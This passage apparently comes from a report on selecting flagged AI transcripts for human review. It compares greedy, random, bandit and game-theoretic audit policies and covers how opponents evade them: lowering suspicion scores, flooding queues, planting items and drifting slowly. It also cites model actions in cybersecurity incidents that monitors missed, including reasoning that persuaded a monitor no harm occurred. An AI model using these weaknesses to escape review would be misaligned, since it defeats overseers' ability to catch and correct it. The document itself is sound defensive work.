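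Repetition doesn't help with deterrence if the opponent gains from each session separately. On average, the opponent completes 49 attempts before the first review, so the penalty still has to be 49 times the gain from one attempt. The calculation for the longer project also assumes that the team can link the project's sessions. If the opponent divides the work among several accounts, reviewing one account may leave the others running.

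A team that reviews whole accounts also has to decide whether to read a little of many accounts or a lot of a few. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two sites to check. If each extra hour at a site raises the chance of detection by more than the hour before, the inspector should choose one site at random and spend all the time there. If each extra hour adds less, the inspector should divide the time between the two sites. So if misuse is obvious from any one session, the team should check many accounts briefly. If a reviewer can recognise it only after piecing together many sessions, the team should choose a few accounts at random and read them thoroughly.

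### When some attempts are worth more than others

An even chance of review is a poor policy if some kinds of misuse are worth far more to the opponent than others. Das and colleagues study people who misreport their circumstances to get a larger benefit. Their solution sets the audit probabilities so that the most tempting false reports all have the same expected gain, u. In the notation used above, the probability of reviewing kind k is

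pₖ = (vₖ − u) / (vₖ + cₖ).

When u is zero, this is the deterrence threshold. If the budget is too small to reach zero, the team lowers u as far as it can.

Suppose 9,000 of the example week's flags concern minor misuse, worth 1 to the opponent, and 1,000 concern serious misuse, worth 10. The penalty is 50 for both:

| Policy for 200 reads | Chance of review, minor | Chance of review, serious | Expected gain, minor | Expected gain, serious |
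|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same chance for all | 2% | 2% | −0.02 | 8.8 |
| Serious flags only | 0% | 20% | 1 | −2 |
| Equal gains | 0.5% | 15.4% | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Deter serious misuse, then use what is left | 0.4% | 16.7% | 0.81 | 0 |

Deterring both kinds of misuse would take 343 reads. With only 200, equalising the gains from the two kinds leaves the opponent with the least to gain. The team might still prefer the last policy, which removes the incentive for serious misuse and raises the gain from minor misuse only slightly. That makes sense if serious misuse harms other people much more than it benefits the opponent.

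Das and colleagues use a similar method to steer offenders towards the kind of misreport that the auditor would rather deal with. They audit all the other tempting kinds of report slightly more than the formula requires, so anyone who still misreports chooses that one. The margin is necessary because they assume that people who are indifferent will do whatever is worst for the auditor.

They also compare fixed audit probabilities with a policy that adjusts them after seeing how many reports of each kind have arrived. Under their assumptions, adjusting gives no advantage. They assume, among other things, that no single person can noticeably change the totals. This may not hold for transcripts, because one user can run thousands of sessions.

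Suspicion scores are harder to use than fixed categories because opponents may be able to lower their own. The effect depends on how much usefulness they give up by doing so. Suppose an attempt is worth 1 if it lands in the high band, 0.5 in the middle band, 0.1 in the low band and nothing if it avoids a flag altogether. A review costs the opponent 10 in total, counting both the lost gain and the penalty. The policies from earlier sections then compare as follows:

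| Policy for 200 reads | High | Middle | Low | Expected finds if nobody adapts | Informed opponent's best expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 200 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0.50, in the middle band |
| In proportion to score | 122 | 61 | 17 | 26 | 0.26, in the middle band |
| In proportion to square root of score | 50 | 79 | 71 | 12 | 0.18, in the middle band |
| Random from flagged pool | 10 | 50 | 140 | 3.3 | 0.80, in the high band |
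| Equal gains | 48 | 114 | 38 | 12 | 0.05, in any band |

Random selection from the whole pool leaves the opponent better off than greedy review does, because it hardly covers the band where attempts are worth most. Randomising works well only if the chance of review is higher where the opponent gains more. If disguising an attempt doesn't reduce its value to the opponent, attempts are worth the same in every band, and the best policy is to give every flag an equal chance of review. A team would have to estimate these gains, perhaps by testing how much useful help a disguised request still gets.

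### Random orders for hospital alerts

Three papers apply this reasoning to the problem of too many security alerts. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Alert Prioritization* (Laszka, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2017) sorts alerts into types. The defender ranks the types and investigates every alert of the top type, then every alert of the next, until the budget runs out. If the order were fixed, an attacker could choose an attack that triggers only types near the bottom. The defender therefore draws the order at random from a set of orders, each with a chosen probability. Laszka and colleagues assume the attacker can work out these probabilities and will choose the best attack against them.

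Their data came from five weekdays of access logs at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where about 8.5 million accesses to patient records produced 863,989 alerts. Finding the best probabilities is computationally hard, so they reduced the problem to six alert types, three departments and 12 patients. Their faster, approximate method came very close to the exact optimum at every budget. On artificial problems with seven alert types, it took under 17 seconds on average, compared with over nine minutes for the exact method. They did not compare either method with a fixed order or with simple random review, so the test shows that a team can compute such a policy, but not how much the team would gain from using it.

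Drawing whole types at random is also riskier than drawing single transcripts. Suppose the 10,000 flags fall into 50 types of 200 each, and the team reads one randomly chosen type each week. Every flag still has a 2% chance of review. But if someone makes 35 attempts of the same type in one week, the team will read either all of them or none. The chance that it reads at least one is 2%, compared with 51% if it drew 200 single transcripts at random.

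Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, reduce this problem by limiting how much of the budget each type can use, so the first type in the order, which is still random, can't use it all. They also model many possible attackers, each of whom chooses one target or does nothing, and treat the number of false alarms as uncertain. They assume that attackers are fully rational, that the auditor knows who the possible attackers are, and that whatever an attacker gains, the auditor loses.

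In a small artificial example with five attackers and about 19 alerts per period, the attackers' combined expected gain under the best policy fell quickly as the budget grew:

| Alerts the auditor can investigate | Attackers' combined expected gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 12.3 |
| 4 | 7.7 |
| 6 | 3.3 |
| 8 | −0.5 |
| 20 | −8.2 |

With a budget of 2, the best policy used four orders, with probabilities of 38%, 36%, 14% and 12%. Attacking was no longer worthwhile once the auditor could investigate about 40% of alerts. The simple threshold gives a similar figure, since the gains and penalties in the example were nearly equal.

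Yan and colleagues then tested their policy on 28 workdays of Vanderbilt logs and a public set of 1,000 credit applications. They compared it with three others: random orders with the same spending limits, random limits with the best orders for those limits, and a fixed order that investigated the most damaging types first. Their policy had the lowest losses on both datasets. The fixed order did very poorly because attackers could predict it. On the hospital data, the auditor's loss reached zero with a budget of 90 investigations, meaning that every potential attacker was better off not attacking.

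Those 90 investigations would cover about 21% of an average day's alerts in the test, ten times the share that the example team can read. Yan and colleagues chose the attacker's penalty (15) and gains (10 to 27) themselves and did not test how sensitive the results were to these values. With similar penalties, a 2% chance of review would deter hardly anyone.

### Training the attacker and the defender together

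Both hospital models treat each attack as a single event. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models a contest that continues over many periods. In each period, the attacker sees which alerts are waiting and which ones the defender has already investigated. The attacker also knows the defender's probabilities, but not which alerts the defender will draw in that period.

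There are far too many possible policies to list, so Tong and colleagues train neural networks to find good ones:

1. Start with a few simple policies for each side.
2. Calculate the best random mixture of the defender's policies against the best mixture of the attacker's.
3. Train a new attacker policy to do as well as possible against the defender's mixture, and a new defender policy against the attacker's.
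4. Add both to the lists and repeat until neither side can improve much.

In their tests, this took fewer than 15 rounds. The defender always investigates any alert type that innocent activity never triggers, and chooses at random which of the others to investigate.

The first test used Suricata, a program that detects network intrusions, on recorded traffic containing seven kinds of attack. Tong and colleagues multiplied the false alarms by 100, to about 92,000 every half hour, to imitate a larger network. The defender could investigate between 500 and 1,500 alerts, or roughly 0.5% to 1.6%, which is close to the example team's 2%. The trained policy's losses were about 50% lower than those from dividing the budget equally among alert types. Following Suricata's own fixed priorities led to higher losses than the equal split.

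Part of the gain came from differences in how many alerts each attack triggers. One password-guessing attack produced 1,230 alerts of a type that normally has about 7,200 false alarms, so 20 random investigations of that type would catch it about 96% of the time. A web attack produced only six alerts among about 1,600 false alarms, so the defender would need around 175 investigations for an even chance of catching it. The trained policy can investigate fewer alerts of the first type and use the time saved on the second. A transcript team can't save time like this if each bad session produces only one flag, so it should expect a smaller gain.

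The second test used 284,807 credit card transactions, fewer than 0.2% of them fraudulent, with three alert types and about 96 false alarms per period. The comparison included GAIN, which works like Laszka and colleagues' strict orders, and RIO, which works like Yan and colleagues' orders with limits. The trained policy's losses were typically at least 25% lower than those of any alternative. In some cases, GAIN and RIO did worse than dividing the budget equally. Tong and colleagues attribute this to GAIN and RIO planning for one period at a time while the attacker adapts over several. *SAC-AP* (2022), a later paper that also uses reinforcement learning, makes the same criticism of both methods.

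The trained policy's losses rose only modestly when the defender misjudged how many attacks the opponent could carry out, by about 5% in the intrusion test and less than 10% in the fraud test. The policy protects against informed attackers but can give up some performance against naive ones. When the attacker in the fraud test simply chose the most damaging attacks first, RIO did 8% better than the trained policy with a small review budget and 13% better with a large one.

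### How enforcement changes what the enforcer learns

The alert models give the defender reliable information about what attacks look like, which real teams have to get partly from their own reviews. Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2024), in *Predictive Enforcement*, study how this affects policing. In their model, a neighbourhood switches at random between a safe state, with no opportunities for crime, and a high-crime state. The police discover crimes only through enforcement. Che and colleagues compare three policies:

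- A non-predictive policy ignores recent data and relies on the long-run average.
- A greedy policy enforces whenever the current estimate of crime makes it worthwhile that day.
- A forward-looking policy also counts the value of what the police will learn.

In the long run, greedy enforcement is provably no better than ignoring the data. When patrols find nothing, the estimated risk falls until the expected benefit of a patrol equals its cost. The police then cut back, so they learn less and the estimate stops falling. At that point patrolling and staying away are equally good, so cutting back brings no gain. The police would gain only if they became more confident that the area is safe, which would take more patrols. The forward-looking policy continues to patrol at lower estimates of risk, and does better when crime rates are neither very high nor very low. Greedy enforcement can also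 beat ignoring the data if residents report crimes.

Che and colleagues then let potential offenders respond to enforcement. Each offends if the expected level of enforcement is below a threshold equal to the gain from the crime divided by the penalty. If the police could commit to a level just above that threshold, nobody would offend. But once crime disappears, the police have no immediate reason to keep patrolling, and potential offenders know this. So if the police can't commit, some crime has to continue for enforcement to be worthwhile.

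In one of their examples, the neighbourhood is in the high-crime state half the time, with an average of four opportunities for crime per period in that state. Each crime causes 1 unit of harm, and full enforcement costs 1.5 per period. With the non-predictive policy, offenders take 75% of their opportunities and the total loss is 1.5 per period. If half of full enforcement is enough to deter them, a binding commitment prevents all the crime at a cost of 0.75 per period.

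Raising the penalty would not reduce the 75%, because the police would respond by enforcing less. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with an earlier version of this result. The result depends on what the inspector gains from catching someone. In their own game, the inspector collects the fine, so a larger fine does reduce violations.

Forward-looking police have a continuing reason to patrol, because they want the information. This partly commits them to patrolling, and offenders respond by committing fewer crimes. These results are theoretical, and a model with one neighbourhood and two states leaves out a great deal, but a review team could easily face the same problem. If reviews deter one kind of misuse, the team will find almost none of it, and managers who judge reviewers by how much they find will want to move the reviews elsewhere. A fixed minimum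 number of reviews for each serious kind of misuse would protect against this, if managers keep to it when reviewers stop finding that misuse.

### What carries over to users and models

For most users, the worst outcome of a review is losing their account. At a 2% chance of review, a user completes 49 flagged attempts on average before a reviewer reads one, so a ban deters them only if they would lose more from it than they gain from those 49 attempts. A business that has built its products on the model would lose far more, but someone who can open a new account in minutes would lose almost nothing. Identity checks and other measures that make accounts harder to replace may deter people in the second group more than extra reviews would. Reporting serious cases to the police, where the law allows it, would also raise the penalty.

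It is much less clear what would count as a penalty for a model. A company can retrain, restrict or withdraw a model, but audit games assume an opponent who weighs a possible loss against a possible gain. A model's behaviour may not depend on such a calculation, and its information about the chance of review may be wrong. Gans and Holden avoid the problem by having the developer write the penalty into the training objective, but their result depends on how well that training works.

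The calculation for repeated attempts carries over to models more easily because it doesn't depend on deterrence. One model may run in thousands of sessions at once. If it misbehaves in 35 flagged sessions, random review at 2% has about a 51% chance of including at least one of them. A confirmed case is also evidence about every other session the same model runs, whereas the team learns little about other users from catching one. If a model misbehaves only once, the chance of reviewing that session is still 2%, and that one case might be the most serious.

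Many opponents will not know the policy. Some users are careless, and others don't expect anyone to read their sessions. If nobody adapts, greedy review finds 40 bad transcripts and the policy that equalises gains finds 12, so preparing for informed opponents when there are none means finding 28 fewer. But opponents can adapt to a policy without studying it. In Kolokoltsov and colleagues' evolutionary version of the inspection game, people copy others who seem to be doing better. If users share what has worked for them, their behaviour could shift towards the unread part of the pool without anyone knowing where the cut-off is.

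### Secrecy and randomness

A company could also keep a greedy policy and hide the cut-off, but this works only while the cut-off stays secret. A former employee might reveal it, and users can learn something about it by comparing which sessions led to bans. Once opponents know the cut-off, the policy gives no protection below it. Under a random policy, an opponent who learns that serious flags have a 15% chance of review still faces that chance. Blocki et al. and Laszka et al. both follow the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

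A random policy still requires secrecy, but only about the result of the draw. Tong and colleagues point out that the defender can make the draw after all the alerts for the period have arrived, so an attacker cannot discover the result in advance. A review team can do the same by drawing transcripts only after the sessions are over and the logs are complete. If it instead draws a list of accounts on Monday and watches them all week, anyone who sees the list knows which accounts will go unwatched until the following Monday.

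A review team has good reason to keep its scores and past verdicts private, even if it randomises its reviews. When Che and colleagues let offenders see the same crime records as the police, all three enforcement policies produced the same loss. Offenders could work out what the police believed and adjust to it, which removed the advantage of the forward-looking policy.

Too much secrecy weakens deterrence, because people respond to the chance of review they expect. If users believe that nobody reads their sessions, an actual 15% chance of review will catch some of them but won't discourage any. A company could publish a minimum chance of review for serious flags while keeping the scores, verdicts and random draws secret. The team would have to be able to maintain the published figure, since users will stop believing it if they notice that bans are rarer than it implies.

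## What each policy misses, threat by threat

Every way of choosing transcripts leaves some unread, and how much that matters depends on the threat. Five threats look very different in the review queue: a known, conspicuous abuse; a new kind of failure that gets low scores; a single serious act that seems ordinary; a large number of harmless flags; and a long run of good behaviour that leads the team to stop checking.

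To compare policies on the example week, we need one concrete version of each:

| Policy | High | Middle | Low | Version used here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 200 | 0 | 0 | Highest scores first |
| Random | 10 | 50 | 140 | Random draw from all flags |
| Active search | 200 | 0 | 0 | Starts in the high band, then follows whatever resembles confirmed cases |
| Rare-category detection | 100 | 0 | 100 | One read from each of 100 low-band clusters, the rest greedy |
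| Bandit | 187 | 7 | 6 | Upper confidence bound rule, weekly average over the first year |
| Game-based randomisation | 48 | 114 | 38 | Equal gains for the opponent in every band |

### Known and conspicuous abuse

This threat appears near the top of the reviewers' list every week, often from the same accounts. Suppose one account produces a single bad transcript a week, always in the high band. Greedy review has a 40% chance of opening it each week, so the average wait is 2.5 weeks. The bandit takes about as long. Rare-category detection takes five weeks on average, game-based randomisation about ten and random review 50. Active search is as fast as greedy review at first, and becomes faster if the account's sessions resemble cases reviewers have already confirmed.

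Heavier abuse is easier to catch. If the account produces ten such transcripts a week, greedy review has a better than 99% chance of opening at least one in the first week, compared with 64% for game-based randomisation and 18% for random review. The last two are slower because they direct more reviews to other transcripts, so a team worried only about this threat has no reason to use them.

### A new kind of failure with low scores

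The ten unnamed cases sit among 7,000 low-band flags in a greedy team's queue, and the team's reports would look the same without them.

If the team sets aside 40 reads a week for random low-band transcripts, giving up about eight finds in the high band, it has a 6% chance of opening an unnamed case in any one week and about a 50% chance within twelve weeks. By then, about 120 such cases would have passed through the pool. Game-based randomisation reads almost as many low-band transcripts and needs 13 weeks for an even chance, while random review needs three and a half. Rare-category detection takes one week if the ten cases have a cluster to themselves and almost a year if they share one with 690 harmless transcripts.

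The bandit has a 36% chance of finding at least one of the ten cases in its first year. It then samples the low band less and less, so that chance takes about eight years to reach 50%. Greedy review and active search never select any of the ten on their own, but once another policy has found the first case, active search is the quickest way to find the other nine.

Reviewers who open the transcript may still miss this kind of failure, because neither their guidelines nor the monitor's instructions describe it. If they recognise it only half the time, the twelve weeks become 24.

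Uncertainty sampling, another common way to explore, picks the items whose classification is most uncertain. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) calls it a very good way to discover unknown classes. It wouldn't help in the example week, because the monitor confidently misclassifies these transcripts, giving them about a 0.2% chance of being bad.

### A single grave act that looks ordinary

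A model or user might do something very serious once, in a session that otherwise looks like routine work. If the monitor flags the transcript at all, it probably lands in the low band. A reviewer has a 2% chance of opening it under random review, 1.4% under rare-category detection if it falls in an average cluster, 0.5% under game-based randomisation and less than 0.1% under the bandit. Greedy review and active search don't open it. If the transcript lands in the middle band, game-based randomisation gives the highest chance of review, at 4.6%.

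If the monitor doesn't flag the transcript, it is one of 990,000 unflagged that week. A team that used its whole weekly budget to read a random sample of them would have a 1 in 4,950 chance of opening it. Reading that week's unflagged transcripts for a full year would raise the chance to only about 1%.

When an act happens only once, policies that learn from their finds have nothing to learn from, however long they run. Active search needs similar transcripts, clustering needs a group of them, and a bandit needs repeated rewards.

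In 2026 Anthropic found that a model's reasoning could lead a monitor to conclude that no real harm was happening, so a grave act can score low even when the transcript records every step. A team can address this by listing actions that people always check whatever the score, such as publishing software to a public site. If 50 transcripts a week contained a listed action, reading all of them would mean about ten fewer finds, but someone would be certain to open the transcript with the grave act, provided that act was on the list.

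### A flood of harmless flags

Suppose 5,000 harmless transcripts score in the high band in one week. Someone may have sent them to keep the reviewers busy, or a product update may have set off the monitor by accident.

Reviewers would notice almost at once. The number of flags rises by half, and the share of bad transcripts in the high band falls from 20% to 1.8%. In a normal week, 20 reads in a row from the high band have only about a 1% chance of all being clean.

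The flood reduces finds under every policy, even when someone notices it. Greedy review drops from 40 finds to 3.6, game-based randomisation from 12 to 3.2, and random review from 3.3 to 2.2. The policies end up nearly equal because the score no longer distinguishes well between transcripts. If the flood outscored everything else, greedy review would find nothing, while the other two would do no worse than they do here.

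Grouping similar transcripts helps if the flood is repetitive. With a limit of three reads per group, a flood from one script takes up three reads. Active search gets much the same benefit without a limit, because each clean verdict lowers the ranking of similar transcripts. But if the flood comes from 500 different scripts, each run ten times, the limit still leaves 1,500 harmless transcripts alongside the 500 already in the high band, and greedy review finds ten harmful ones.

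A second monitor can also help, because its queue may have few alerts even when the first monitor's queue is flooded. In Tong and colleagues' intrusion data, one attack set off 862 alerts of a type that normally has about 1,600 false alarms, but only two of a type that normally has about 44,100. A random alert of the first type has roughly a one in three chance of belonging to the attack, compared with one in 22,000 for the second type.

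Invalid reports flooded the security queue of curl, a widely used data transfer tool whose project paid rewards for valid ones. According to Slashdot's *Curl Creator Mulls Nixing Bug Bounty Awards To Stop AI Slop* (2025), about 20% of that year's submissions were low-quality AI output and about 5% were genuine vulnerabilities. The project received only about two reports a week, so a genuine one came about every ten weeks. Checking them all still overwhelmed the small volunteer team. Most of the invalid reports were not AI slop, so filtering out AI text would not have solved the problem.

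The curl project stopped paying rewards for bug reports at the end of January 2026. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project as saying the incentives had caused "overload and abuse". An AI company has no such reward to remove, but it can limit how much of the review queue one customer can fill.

### Items planted to attract the reviewers

A few planted items can have the same effect as a flood if they fit the selection rule. The evidence comes from active learning, in which a program chooses which items people label and then trains on the labels.

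In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Active Transfer Learning*, Müller and Böttinger (2021) added 500 altered images to a pool with about eight times as many normal ones. The program used all 500 of its label requests on the altered images, whereas random selection would have chosen about 12.6% of them. The trained model's accuracy fell from 86% to 34%, although every label was correct. The attacker knew which public model turned the images into numerical features, but not the selection rule or the classifier trained on those features. A review team that measures similarity with a public embedding model may give outsiders the same knowledge. Retraining the feature model removed the effect completely, but retraining takes many more labels than such a project usually has.

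In Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, the attacker wanted to plant a hidden weakness: the trained model would misclassify any image that contained a certain faint pattern. Only 0.5% of the pool was altered. In one of their image tests, the results were:

| Selection rule | Altered images chosen for labelling | Images with the pattern that the model then misclassified |
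|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.6% | 16.4% |
| Uncertainty, measured by the gap between the top two classes | 35.5% | 30.0% |
| Uncertainty, measured over all classes | 89.4% | 43.7% |

Accuracy on normal images didn't change noticeably, so routine performance checks would not have revealed the problem. But the attacker had full access to the model. When Zhi and colleagues prepared the images using a different model, the images were selected, and the attack succeeded, only about as often as under random selection. This is another reason to keep a monitor's details private.

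Mixing selection rules also reduces the damage. Miller and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten fives from sixes while an attacker added one misleading image before each choice. Uncertainty sampling performed best without the attack and worst with it. Random selection worked well under attack but trained the classifier less efficiently without one. They also tested a mixture that switched at random between uncertainty sampling and a rule that chose the image expected to improve the classifier most. The mixture resisted the attack, and its proportions made little difference when there was no attack. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (2019), a review of defences, adds that mixing serves several purposes of labelling at once, including finding unknown classes.

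These experiments used small image classifiers, some trained on only a few dozen labels, so the percentages won't carry over to language-model monitors. A monitor that follows written instructions and doesn't retrain on reviewers' labels avoids this kind of damage, but planted transcripts can still waste its reviewers' time.

### A long record of good behaviour

The last threat is a source, such as an account, product or model, whose transcripts are harmless for months and then change. The change may be deliberate or result from a software update. Reviewers see a long series of clean verdicts, so spending less time on that source seems sensible.

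Bandit methods are especially vulnerable because they gain efficiency by moving away from unrewarding options. If reviewers found nothing in the low band, the upper confidence bound rule would assign it about 320 reads in the first year, 60 in the second and 35 in the third.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, prove that this weakness is unavoidable. If a rule's regret over T choices grows only as log T when payoffs are fixed, its regret must be at least of the order of T / log T when payoffs can change suddenly. Such a rule tries a poor option so rarely that it is slow to notice when the option improves. A rule designed for change can get close to √T. Over the example team's 10,400 reads a year, ignoring constants, regret would be about 1,100 for the first rule and 100 for the second.

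The two remedies they analyse are discounting old records, as described earlier, and counting only the most recent results. If the example team discounted its records by 10% a week, it would keep reading about 17 low-band transcripts a week for as long as it used the upper confidence bound rule. It would lose about seven of its 40 weekly finds as a result.

Active search can fail in the same way on a single account. In the formula that Garnett and colleagues used, each clean verdict on a similar transcript lowers the estimated risk. Nine clean neighbours lower a transcript's estimate from 0.20 to 0.02, which moves it from the high band to the level of the middle band. If the account then turns harmful in sessions that closely resemble the old ones, active search ranks the new sessions too low. Rare-category detection has a similar weakness if the team skips clusters it has already judged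 harmless.

Random review doesn't depend on the past record, so every flag keeps its 2% chance of review. Game-based randomisation is equally steady if managers don't reduce the number of reviews after a quiet period. Greedy review with a fixed monitor is also safe if the new behaviour scores high, but it becomes vulnerable when the company retrains the monitor on the clean verdicts.

Network security studies have reached different conclusions about how easily gradual changes can mislead a detector that learns from recent data. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) found that attackers could substantially raise their chance of evading a network anomaly detector by influencing its training data. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) found that some neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were robust to such attacks, even though they kept training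 on new data. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* derives limits that may explain part of the difference. It shows that an unconstrained attacker can succeed, but that constraints such as a cap on the detector's false positives can make the attack arbitrarily difficult.

False verdicts can also create a clean record. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018) studied an attacker who changes the payoffs that a bandit method records. In a simulation with two options and 10,000 rounds, an epsilon-greedy rule chose the worse option 9,994 times under attack and six times without it. The total change needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds, because the attacker has to interfere only when the rule tries the better option, which soon becomes rare.

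*Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that bandit rules built for payoffs that an opponent controls are also vulnerable. The attacker changes the payoffs so that their preferred option has the best record, and any rule with low regret then chooses it almost every time. Other researchers have designed randomised rules that limit the harm from corrupted payoffs. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) describes that work as complementary to its own attacks.

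Users can't normally edit a reviewer's verdict, and a verdict of good or bad leaves much less room for manipulation than the unlimited changes allowed in Jun and colleagues' model. Suppose the example team has found 20 bad transcripts in 100 high-band reads and one in 50 middle-band reads. Reviewers would have to clear every bad transcript in the next 900 high-band reads, about 180 of them, before the high band's recorded rate of bad transcripts fell below the middle band's. Human reviewers are unlikely to be that consistently wrong, but an AI judge with a systematic blind spot could be.

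A policy may detect a change too late to prevent harm. *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) reports tests in which the readings of a simulated hopping robot gradually drifted. At moderate rates of drift, the robot fell within about 30 steps, but the detectors needed about 50 steps of data. When the drift was faster, the detectors reacted before the fall. The robot often fell even with almost no drift, so the exact gap means little. Similarly, a team that reviews flags once a week is likely to be too late to stop harm that takes an afternoon.

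### What a better policy can't fix

A bad transcript gets caught only if the company logs it, the monitor receives and flags it, the team selects it for review, and the reviewer recognises the problem. A review policy changes only which flagged transcripts the team selects, so it makes no difference if any other step fails completely.

Suppose reviewers recognise 80% of the bad transcripts they open. If they read all 10,000 flags, they would find 131 of the example week's 184 bad transcripts. They would misjudge 33 and never see the 20 that the monitor didn't flag. With 200 reads, greedy review is expected to find 32, so a larger budget could find up to 99 more. No other policy is expected to find more than 32 with 200 reads, but another policy can change which bad transcripts the team finds.

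When a missed case comes to light, the team can trace where it was missed. If the monitor flagged it and nobody opened it, a different allocation of reviews might have caught it. If a reviewer opened and cleared it, the team needs better guidelines, more time per transcript or a second reader. If the monitor scored it as harmless, the team needs to improve the monitor.

A different detector can sometimes catch incidents that every reading policy would miss. Anthropic tested its systems on three of the cybersecurity incidents described earlier. A classifier in Claude Code that judges each action before it runs would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. The offline monitor missed only the Mythos 5 incident, so the two systems together would have caught all three. Three related incidents are too few to show how well the combination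 works in general. Using both would also produce more flags, and Anthropic doesn't use the classifier in cybersecurity tests because it flags too much there.

Sometimes the transcript lacks the evidence. In the internal research model's case, the offline monitor flagged only the model's own comments, not its tool calls or their results. Anthropic suggests it may be hard to tell from the transcript alone that any harm occurred. If so, a human reader would have the same difficulty, and the team would need records from the affected systems.

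The table brings together the results for the example week. Except in the last row, it assumes that reviewers recognise every bad transcript they open:

| Policy | Known abuse: average wait to open a weekly high-band offender | New low-scoring kind: time to an even chance of opening one | Single grave act in the low band: chance of opening it | Flood of 5,000 flags: weekly finds before and after | Long clean record: effect on later reads |
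|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 2.5 weeks | Never | 0% | 40, then 3.6 | None, unless the monitor retrains on the verdicts |
| Random | 50 weeks | 3.5 weeks | 2% | 3.3, then 2.2 | None |
| Active search | 2.5 weeks or less | Never, unless something else finds the first | 0% | 40, then 3.6 if the flood is varied; little change if it is repetitive | Similar transcripts fall in the ranking |
| Rare-category detection | 5 weeks | 1 week to almost a year, depending on the clusters | 1.4% in an average cluster | 20, then 2 | Fewer, if the team skips cleared clusters |
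| Bandit | 2.7 weeks | About 8 years | Under 0.1% | 38, then 3.5 | Far fewer, unless the team discounts old records |
| Game-based randomisation | 10 weeks | 13 weeks | 0.5% | 12, then 3.2 | None, if managers keep the reads in place |
| Can a better policy fix it? | Yes | Yes, if reviewers recognise the new kind | Hardly; the monitor, logs or action list must expose it | Partly, by grouping similar flags | Yes, if the change leaves a trace that reviewers can recognise |

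## Dividing a week's reviews and checking that the division works

No single policy covers every threat, so a team has to split its 200 reviews between known harm and everything else. It should decide the split before choosing any transcripts, because it usually can't work out inclusion probabilities afterwards.

### The weekly procedure

1. Set the list of actions that people always check, whatever the score. Transcripts containing them use up the budget first, and someone reads them on the day they arrive. The list needs a weekly limit, or it will absorb the whole budget.
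2. Decide what counts as one review. A single transcript is enough to judge one grave act, but misuse spread over many sessions calls for reading the whole account, and a script run thousands of times calls for treating the cluster as one item. This choice affects the probabilities. If the team draws 2% of flagged transcripts and then reads the whole account behind each, an account with one flag has a 2% chance of review and an account with ten flags has an 18% chance.
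3. Group near-duplicates and read at most three from each group, chosen at random. In a group of 60, each of the three stands for 20 transcripts.
4. Divide the remaining reviews between the transcripts with the highest expected value and random draws from each band.
5. Before anyone opens a transcript, record its inclusion probability, the draw it came from, and the versions of the model and monitor.
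6. Update the ranked list as verdicts arrive, moving up transcripts that resemble confirmed cases, but leave the random draws alone. At the end of the week, calculate finds per read for each band and each kind of harm.
7. After any change to the model or monitor, start new estimates. Run the new monitor on every transcript that people have already judged, which takes no reading time, and see which confirmed cases it would miss. After a model change, also compare the new model's actions with the old one's, as Zhong and colleagues do with groups of agents, and read examples of whatever has become more common.

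In step 4, expected value is the review value that Park and colleagues proposed, which is a review's likely benefit divided by its reading time. They point out that when reading times differ, sorting by this ratio is only a shortcut. Finding the best set exactly is a knapsack problem, which means choosing the most valuable items that fit in a limited space. The shortcut goes wrong mainly when a very long transcript would use up much of the remaining time. In their test, the formula also never selected any cases of one of the more harmful kinds of error, which is a good reason to settle the always-read list first.

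### One division of the 200 reviews

In the example week, a team might divide its reviews like this:

| Reviews | How the team chooses them | Chance of selection | Expected bad transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Highest expected value, all in the high band | Certain | 20 |
| 20 | Random from the rest of the high band | 1 in 20 | 4 |
| 20 | Random from the middle band | 1 in 125 | 0.4 |
| 20 | Random from the low band | 1 in 350 | 0.04 |
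| 20 | Random from unflagged traffic | 1 in 49,500 | 0.0004 |
| 10 | Seeded transcripts | Set by the team | No real ones |
| 10 | Second readings of transcripts that a reviewer cleared | Set by the team | None, if first readers never err |

The first two rows are the 120 reviews chosen by expected value. Drawing the last 20 of them at random does not lower their expected value here, because every high-band transcript is equally likely to be bad. The random draw lets the team estimate how much harm remains in that band. The example also assumes that everything on the always-read list falls in the high band.

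With this division, reviewers find about 24 bad transcripts a week instead of 40, but the other 80 reviews let the team estimate the harm in the flagged pool. One week's estimate has a standard error of about 110 against a true number of 164, but after six months of stable traffic the standard error of the average falls to about 22. That is accurate enough to show that most of the harm in the pool goes unread.

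Reading the middle band tests whether the monitor's ranking still works. Over three months, these reads turn up about five bad transcripts in 260, enough to distinguish a 2% rate from 10% but not from 3%. They would also give some warning if attackers moved just below the high band. The low-band reads have a 50% chance of including at least one of the ten unnamed cases within about 24 weeks, and a 77% chance within a year.

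Reads of unflagged transcripts are the hardest to justify. Reviewers choosing these transcripts at random would find a bad one about once in 48 years. The reads can also reveal missing logs or a product that the monitor doesn't cover, but a few a week would be enough for that. Most of them would be more useful for checking a second AI system's alarms. If that system is as accurate as the one in the earlier example, reviewers reading 20 of its alarms a week would find a bad transcript about every five weeks.

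### When to change the shares

The shares in this table are judgements, and a team should adjust them once it has its own figures:

| Situation | By expected value | Middle | Low | Unflagged | Seeds and second readings | Expected finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 120 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 24 |
| First weeks of a new deployment | 80 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 17 |
| Stable model, monitor and traffic | 150 | 15 | 15 | 5 | 15 | 30 |
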